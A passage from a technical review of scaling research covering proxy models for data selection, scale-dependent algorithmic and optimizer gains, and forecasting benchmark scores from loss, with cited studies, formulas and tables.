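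The proof also requires the model to train long enough to nearly fit its data, but in practice the proxies stop far short of that. At a learning rate of 10^−6, each weight can move by only about 0.01 in 11,000 steps. The one-step calculation describes such a run better than the theorem does, but it doesn't cover what a model learns later. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

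The experiments cover a small range of sizes. The largest targets were eight times the size of the 125-million-parameter proxy, while the Olmo 3 team's largest model was about a thousand times the size of its proxies. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, but the correlation stayed above 0.85 in a smaller test with 14 datasets and up to 160 tokens per parameter. No run repeated any data, so the method does not address the repetition problem described above.

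The validation set raises a more basic doubt, because the main results use loss on the Pile and 10 of the 23 datasets come from the Pile. The loss of a proxy that has barely moved from its starting point mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. If datasets from the Pile do well at every size, they raise the correlation without making it easier to choose between two web collections. The best of the six filtered mixtures was the one with the most poorly rated text. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality filter is imperfect, but it may equally reflect the unusual variety of the Pile.

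Very small rates improved the rankings on nearly all of the separate parts of the Pile and the five benchmarks, so the result does not depend on one average. But a developer who wants a model that reasons well needs a validation set that reflects reasoning. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text, the average correlation with scores on six difficult benchmarks was only 0.36. Those models differed in size and post-training as well as data, so this is a harder test than comparing datasets, but it suggests that general validation loss is a weak guide to reasoning ability.

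Whether to tune settings separately for each dataset depends on how the developer works. If a separate team will tune the large model after the data is chosen, the best achievable loss is the right criterion. If the settings come from an earlier model, as most did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, performance at those settings matters more. Developers can also tune the proxies directly. Training a 125-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, so trying six learning rates on 23 datasets takes about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute for pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model. A large laboratory can easily spare that much compute, and it would not have to rely on models that have hardly learned anything.

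### Why other experiments look more favourable

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that the choice of training data mostly affects the losses of small and large models in similar ways. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on 10 datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the largest model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. On some tests this was true even when the small model did no better than chance. The correlation was noticeably weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, for a 40-million-parameter model trained with 1/370 of the largest model's compute.

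They also used the proxies to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data beat a random sample for every proxy size they tried, from 125 million parameters up, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the target's. Selecting individual documents may need a larger proxy than comparing whole datasets.

In *Olmix*, which describes the method behind the Olmo 3 data mixture, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested how small a proxy model can be. They trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of 24 topics from DCLM and compared their average bits per byte on 52 tasks. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation of about 0.89 or higher with the large models, while those with 1 million had a correlation of 0.73. The earlier RegMix paper recommended proxies with 1 million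 parameters, but Chen and colleagues found that the models in its published code had closer to 15 million.

Part of the difference from the other results comes from the units. If the scores of small and large models follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation ρ corresponds to a decision accuracy of

½ + (1/π) × arcsin(2 × sin(πρ/6))

The last column of the table uses this formula, except in the first row.

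| Experiment | Candidates | Proxy and target | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 datasets | 150 million, 1 billion | – | about 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, normal rate | 23 datasets | 125 million, 774 million | below 0.75 | below 78% |
| Wang and colleagues, very small rate | 23 datasets | 125 million, 1 billion | above 0.95 | above 90% |
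| Chen and colleagues | Mixtures of 24 topics | 1 million, 1 billion | 0.73 | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixtures of 24 topics | 30 million, 1 billion | 0.90 | 86% |

Converted to decision accuracy, a correlation of 0.90 is only about six points better than the 80% result. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of measure, since Chen's and Khaddaj's teams compared losses at both sizes while Magnusson's team had to predict accuracy. The choice of measure can't explain everything, because Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte at both sizes and found that 60-million-parameter models ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly on MMLU and HellaSwag, but only 69% on the average of 30 tasks.

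The choice of candidate datasets probably matters at least as much. Khaddaj's ten datasets included single sources such as Wikipedia, which differ greatly from one another, and random mixtures of 24 topics can also differ greatly. Magnusson's 25 datasets included several versions of DCLM that differed only in how strictly they were filtered, and Wang's reversal involved two versions of the same collection. A high correlation across very different datasets is weak evidence that a proxy can tell which of two similar datasets is better, and data teams often have to choose between similar datasets.

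The large models in the Olmix experiment also used the same learning rate, so the experiment could not show an advantage that appears only after tuning. In that respect it is closer to *DataDecide* than to Wang's test.

Errors in the small models matter most when a developer takes only the top candidate, because the highest score is often due to luck. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used a formula fitted to 30-million-parameter models to choose a mixture. At 1 billion parameters, the mixture with the best predicted score did worse than one they had kept closer to the natural proportions of the data. Testing several candidates at a larger scale also reduces the risk. In Wang's experiments, the best dataset on a short list chosen with proxies at normal learning rates could still have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall, while a short list from proxies at very small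 rates came close to the best. A developer without the compute for a full search can still run the leading candidates at two learning rates and treat any pair whose order changes as undecided.

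## Comparing architectures and optimizers across scales

Developers also use small runs to choose between architectures and between optimizers. These comparisons are easier than dataset comparisons in one respect, because both models can train on the same text, so researchers can compare their losses directly. Researchers usually summarize the result as a compute-efficiency gain, the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. With a gain of 2, the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute. Many papers report a single gain, and readers tend to assume that it holds at every scale.

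### Why the gain is not one number

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute. Suppose the old method's loss is E + a × C^(−p) and the new method's is E + b × C^(−q). Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the old method's compute. If the slopes p and q are equal, the gain is the same everywhere. If the new method has the steeper curve, the gain grows with compute.

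Gundlach's team fitted such curves to a Transformer and to an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. With E set to 1.9 for both, the constants were 86.2 and 0.093 for the Transformer and 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The values in the table are calculated from these rounded constants.

| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 8.13 | 8.50 | 0.5 |
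| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

The largest Transformer in the experiments took only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, so most of the rows are extrapolations. On these curves the LSTM is better below about 10^13 FLOP. Nobody chooses a language model at that scale, but two curves can cross at any scale, and a team whose experiments all lie below the crossing will reject the method that is better above it. The earlier comparison of normalization layers depended on whether two curves cross like this.

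### Innovations that pay off at scale

Most of the changes Gundlach's team tested had small benefits. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, gave 1.67 over plain gradient descent with momentum.

Gains measured one at a time also did not multiply when combined. The team built a "retro" Transformer with four older components and expected the modern version to be 3.55 times as efficient, the product of the separate gains, but measured only 1.33 times. They suggest that an old component does more harm among modern ones than in its original design. A developer who tests ten changes separately and multiplies the results will therefore probably overestimate the combined gain.

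The modern and retro Transformers had slopes of 0.093 and 0.089, which the team considers practically equal. If this difference is real, the gain would grow 1.8-fold for every millionfold increase in compute. In the LSTM comparison, it would grow 48-fold.

The gain from a better split between parameters and tokens also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's law if Hoffmann's were correct. By their formula, switching to Hoffmann's law improves compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24, so an experiment at the smallest of these budgets would have shown no benefit. The calculation uses Hoffmann's published constants, which Besiroglu's team later corrected, so the exact figures are doubtful.

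Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers is 352-fold. Including the better allocation and the smaller improvements, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain from published models.

The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated across a factor of about 65,000 in compute. When Gundlach's team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The slopes may also be unreliable because the team tuned only the learning rate, in runs with 5% of the usual number of tokens, whereas Lourie's team needed hundreds of configurations to get reliable slopes from models this small. Gundlach's team accepts that better settings might improve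 the LSTM's scaling. The finding that the gain grows with compute is more believable than any particular value, partly because earlier work on speech models also found steeper curves for Transformers.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Under that assumption, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, purely because compute is growing, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold.

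Even the constant factor of two is disputed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain grows with compute. The gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These figures can't both lie on a single rising curve, because the larger gain is at the smaller compute, so the size of the gain remains unsettled.

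Researchers with little compute may never test the methods that most need it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted innovations by whether their benefit depends on compute and tested several on two sizes of a small model. The study left out a full mixture-of-experts model for lack of compute, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

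Optimizer research has the opposite problem, because large gains at small scale seem to fade at larger scale. Several papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the number of tokens Hoffmann recommended.

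They tuned every optimizer separately. Starting from published settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. To measure the speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss.

Much of the new optimizers' claimed advantage came from a weak baseline, because many of the earlier papers had trained AdamW with settings from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as had been claimed for most of the new optimizers.

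The best alternatives were Muon, Soap and Kron, which multiply each weight matrix's gradient by other matrices, while AdamW rescales each entry separately. They were at most 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW for the smallest models and about 1.3 times as fast at 300 and 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast, and Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

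The ranking of the optimizers also depended on training length. Muon was best up to four times the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Production models often train for much longer than that, so a test at the recommended length could easily favour the wrong optimizer. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because the loss curves sometimes crossed while the learning rate was falling.

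*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another controlled comparison of 11 methods, ranked them differently, with the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to batch size. The benchmark's most thorough tuning used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix work partly by averaging out noise, which helps more when batches are small and therefore noisier.

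Whether the new optimizers' advantage shrinks with scale is less clear. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the learning rate with μP, the method described earlier for carrying settings to wider models, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

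At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen's team predicted the best settings from smaller models instead of searching for them, except in one check on AdamW. For Muon, they let only the learning rate vary with scale. A small error in the predicted settings would be enough to explain the decline in Muon's speedup. Wen's longest runs at this size used 193 billion tokens. At that length, Hoffmann's formula implies that a 1.1-fold speedup lowers the loss by about 0.007 and a 1.4-fold speedup by about 0.026. If poor settings raised Muon's loss by 0.02, a true speedup of 1.4 would look like 1.1. In Wen's experiments at 520 million parameters, a single badly chosen setting could raise the loss by about that much and reverse the order of the optimizers.

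The slight decline up to 520 million parameters is harder to dismiss, because Wen's team tuned those models directly. A comparison at 7 billion parameters using both ways of scaling the settings would help settle the question. Each run at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Better data or better models

Small experiments can mislead researchers about the relative value of whole areas of research, as well as about single changes. Patel and Han (2026), in an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked how much of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. For each year, they took one published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size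 for each combination.

Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so the comparison used scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

Adding one effect for the recipe to another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, which Patel and Han take as evidence that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent. But the separate compute gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, do not multiply. Their product is about 44, while the combined improvement Patel and Han report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to about 15 over six years. As with Gundlach's components, the separate figures taken together overstate what a developer gets from adopting everything.

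The split depends heavily on scale. A budget of 10^19 FLOP is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. At that size, little goes wrong in training, so changes that keep large runs stable bring almost no benefit. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has made it possible to use larger amounts of compute. Their figures also leave out techniques that make a model cheaper to run. Every recipe in the comparison is a Transformer, so the figures exclude the gain from switching to Transformers, the largest architectural gain in Gundlach's account.

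The gain from better data could shrink or grow at larger scale. Careful filtering keeps small models from wasting their limited capacity on poor text. Larger models may cope better with such text, and strict filtering leaves less text, which a long run then has to repeat. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. On the other hand, OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, has only about 9 billion tokens. That is enough for a run of 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, which needs about 5.8 billion, but a production run would exhaust it almost at once, and the advantage of a larger modern dataset would grow.

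The benchmarks probably exaggerate the contribution of better data. They test general knowledge in ordinary English, and newer web datasets use filters designed to select text that improves performance on such tests. The Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, but might well do better on programming tests. Benchmark noise also affects the comparison. At the largest budget, one recipe scored below GPT-2 despite a lower loss on held-out text.

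Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty in the model gains is larger than their error bars. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on easy tests, but much weaker evidence about the largest models. For those, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data and a few scale-dependent changes explain most of the measured gains.

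### How often laboratories measure

Scale-dependent gains matter for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. These forecasts often start from the past growth of algorithmic efficiency. If part of that growth came from rising compute, efficiency would grow more slowly once compute stopped rising.

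Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the correction is small for estimates made inside AI companies. The bias is large only if compute grows a lot between discovering a method and measuring its gain. In one of his hypothetical examples, a method gives a gain of 1.1 when a company discovers it and 4 after training compute has grown a thousandfold. But companies probably measure their progress every few months, always against their own recent algorithms.

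He illustrates this with a company that trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of rising compute, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times.

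The measured slopes of Gundlach's curves allow a rough check of Davidson's conclusion. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. Tripling that compute would inflate the gain about 1.5-fold, and increasing it a thousandfold would inflate the gain 15-fold. Few innovations change the slope as much as the Transformer did, so Davidson's conclusion seems right if companies do measure this way, which he says is a guess.

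Extrapolation error could distort the company's estimate more than the effect Davidson describes. To estimate that the 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP, the company has to extend their scaling curve to ten times the compute of its largest 2025 run. By Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP is only about 0.11, so an error of 0.01 in the extrapolated loss would change the estimated compute by a factor of about 1.8.

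Frequent measurement also can't show which methods a company would have found without more compute. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method's benefit over a well-tuned baseline becomes easier to notice as experiments grow. With compute fixed, researchers might overlook the method or reject it after a small test.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions. The most useful data would be the final losses of each year's algorithms at several compute budgets, with settings tuned separately for each algorithm and budget. These should include the new algorithms at the previous year's scale and the old ones at the new scale. Running the old algorithms at the new scale would replace the extrapolated part of their curve with a measurement. A record of when a company discovered each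 method and how the method performed in its first small test would show how many of the later gains depended on the growth in compute.

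## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Researchers mostly compare architectures and optimizers by loss, but people judge a finished model by how well it answers questions or writes code. Developers therefore also try to forecast benchmark scores, usually by predicting a loss from model size and training data, then converting that loss into a score. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average score over 17 tasks this way, and errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in the average.

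### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on each of eight benchmarks for two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models, which came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The small models used the same data mixture as the two larger models and together took less than 1% of the compute used to train the larger ones.

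For each benchmark, the team first fitted Hoffmann's formula to the loss on the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss L to accuracy:

accuracy = top − (top − floor)/(1 + e^(−k × (L − L₀)))

The floor is close to the score from guessing, the top is close to 100%, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Unfinished and finished models fell on the same curve, so the second fit could use about 1,400 checkpoints. A direct fit from model size and tokens to accuracy could use only the 16 finished models and did worse on four of the eight benchmarks.

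HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, has the steepest curve:

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74 × (L − 0.77)))

The table shows how an error of 3% in the predicted loss would change the predicted accuracy.

| True loss | Accuracy at that loss | Forecast if loss is 3% too high | Forecast if loss is 3% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 57.2% | 67.8% |
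| 0.60 | 91.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% |

In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while near the ends the same error hardly changes it. But if a developer's small models all lie at the lower end, their scores give little indication of where the steep part begins. The HellaSwag ladder did not have this problem because, by the fitted formulas, its models' scores ranged from roughly a third to 70%, which extends past the midpoint.

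The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how differently errors pass from the first step to the second. The third column is calculated from the steepest point of each fitted curve.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Most that a loss error of 0.01 can matter | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
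| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.9 points | 5.2 points |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 0.7 points | 8.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 1.2 points | 10.4 points |

The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was poor, but its curve from loss to accuracy is so shallow that the accuracy forecast was still fairly close. For OpenBookQA the loss forecast was nearly right, and most of the error came from the second step. That benchmark has only 500 questions, so its scores are noisy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, both steps made the model look worse than it was, and the errors added up. On Social IQa the errors partly cancelled. The curve was off by 4.7% of the actual accuracy when given the true loss, but the full forecast was off by only 2.0%. A good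 final forecast is therefore weak evidence that both steps are sound.

The same ladder also predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks to within 3 points, using 0.45% of that model's compute. But when the team cut the ladder to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The team also tested the target models before the last stage of training, in which the OLMo 2 developers changed the data, so the forecasts don't cover the finished models.

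### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Many small models do no better than guessing, which gives a score of about 25% on a test with four options. A model that has learned a little may score almost the same. On the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 26% from 25%. The loss on the correct answers can still fall steadily while accuracy stays near 25%.

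The format of a test's questions can determine whether small models score above chance. Bhagia and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model gave its text a lower loss than the text of the other options. In the more usual exam format, the prompt lists the options and the model names a letter, and models below several billion parameters mostly guess. Accuracy in this format jumped on every benchmark at once, at about 70,000 steps in the 7-billion-parameter run and 20,000 in the larger one. The models probably learned how to answer such questions at that point, rather than suddenly acquiring knowledge in every subject. The ladder of small models could not predict the exam scores, so the team had to fit the curve to checkpoints from the two large runs, up to halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the way through the other. The resulting forecasts for MMLU were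 within 0.4 points, but a developer who waits for those checkpoints has already spent much of the training budget.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes benchmark scores harder to predict from loss. If a model gives each correct token probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Loss per token | Probability of each token | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right |
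|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

A steady fall in loss thus looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success, especially for long answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to explain emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

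Schaeffer's team rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

Some jumps remain even under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct answer, which is continuous. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition from different random seeds. They fell into two groups, one much better than the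 other, even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the score that Schaeffer's team used to detect jumps. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below that team's threshold for a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

A model can learn suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped sharply and levelled off again. Different tokens dropped at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. If a benchmark depends on a narrow skill that a model learns all at once, its score could jump without any visible change in the overall loss.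 The choice of measure seems to explain many of the jumps in benchmark scores, but a continuous measure may not remove all of them.

### The wrong answers matter too

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among three wrong options, but wrongly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

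In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of metric affects the correlation between a model's result on each question and its training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer options. The correlation weakened further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

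The probability of the wrong options also tends to rise with compute, probably because they are plausible text too, and a better model gives plausible text more probability. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options differed by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model answers correctly.

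A continuous score does not solve this problem if it also depends on the wrong options. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, smoothed out some apparent jumps in the 2023 study. In the later study, it was no easier to predict from compute than the relative probability of the correct answer. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they have not shown that such trends extrapolate.

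Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler correction, replacing the loss on the correct answer with a loss that takes all the options into account. The new loss predicted accuracy better in the second step, but its values lay so close together that tiny errors in the loss predicted in the first step became large errors in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, the error in the final forecast rose from under 1 point to about 9 or 10 points.

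For some tasks, general loss on web text predicted accuracy better than loss on correct answers. It reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and its average error over the eight benchmarks was also lower. Bhagia's team still recommend the loss on correct answers, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because loss on web text may be a poor predictor for tasks in other fields. They also advise checking how much a benchmark's loss and accuracy fluctuate over the last checkpoints of the largest of the small models. The second step was usually less accurate where the loss fluctuated more, so a developer can identify doubtful forecasts before training the target model.

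### How many tasks follow a simple law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined how often benchmark scores change predictably with loss. For each of the 46 tasks in the published results of Gadre and colleagues, they plotted the models' scores against validation loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) had points that lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss.

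They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. As the loss improved, scores fell in the first group, and rose and then fell in the second. Scores in the third were too noisy to show a clear law, and those in the fourth had no trend. In the fifth, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, in an S-shape.

Some of the remaining 61% of tasks may still be predictable. An S-shaped curve can describe the last group, as it did in Bhagia's ladder, provided that some of the small models have reached its steep part. Some tasks without a trend might also show one in larger models. The researchers state no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so others might classify borderline tasks differently. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a chosen benchmark's score will follow the loss.

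The trend also depended on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured it on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama lay on the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

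Changing the graph's horizontal axis changed the result even though the models were the same, probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 needs to be stronger in general to reach the same loss on code as one trained on RedPajama, so it also does better on tests in ordinary English.

Small differences in the test could matter as much. Ten of Gadre's tasks also appeared in *DataDecide*, by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss of 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints on C4 to put both studies on the same scale. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, but the studies also differed in their prompts and model designs, so no single cause is certain. BoolQ scores showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models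 covered too narrow a range of losses.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

Developers have nevertheless made some accurate forecasts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

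OpenAI also registered a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before training ended. It based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* leaves out the 15 hardest problems and divides the rest into six groups by difficulty. It shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and describes the forecasts for most of the other groups as almost as accurate.

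OpenAI made this forecast easier in two ways. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes gradually, rather than the number of problems solved. It also left out the problems that small models almost never solve, because it could not estimate a pass rate for them. Leaving them out is statistically sensible, but the hardest problems are often the ones that show whether a larger model can do something new.

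The report also includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, so a developer extending that trend would have predicted a decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta predicted the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge from training compute, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly below its largest model's actual score. Bhagia's own ladder did much worse on the same benchmark, missing by more than 10 points. But Meta's result covers only one benchmark, and Meta first had to find the compute-optimal models at many smaller budgets.

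### Equal loss and different data

All these forecasts assume that the relation between loss and ability stays the same from the small models to the large one. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes in training would break it. They compared losses on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed

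task loss = K × (L − E)^κ + E_task

where L is the loss on general text, E and E_task are the lowest losses that training on this data can reach on each, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the model's size, the length of text it processed at once, the learning rate or the schedule hardly moved the curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which handles text very differently, also had little effect. But changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The table shows six models with about 420 million parameters, each after training on about 8 billion tokens.

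| Training data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

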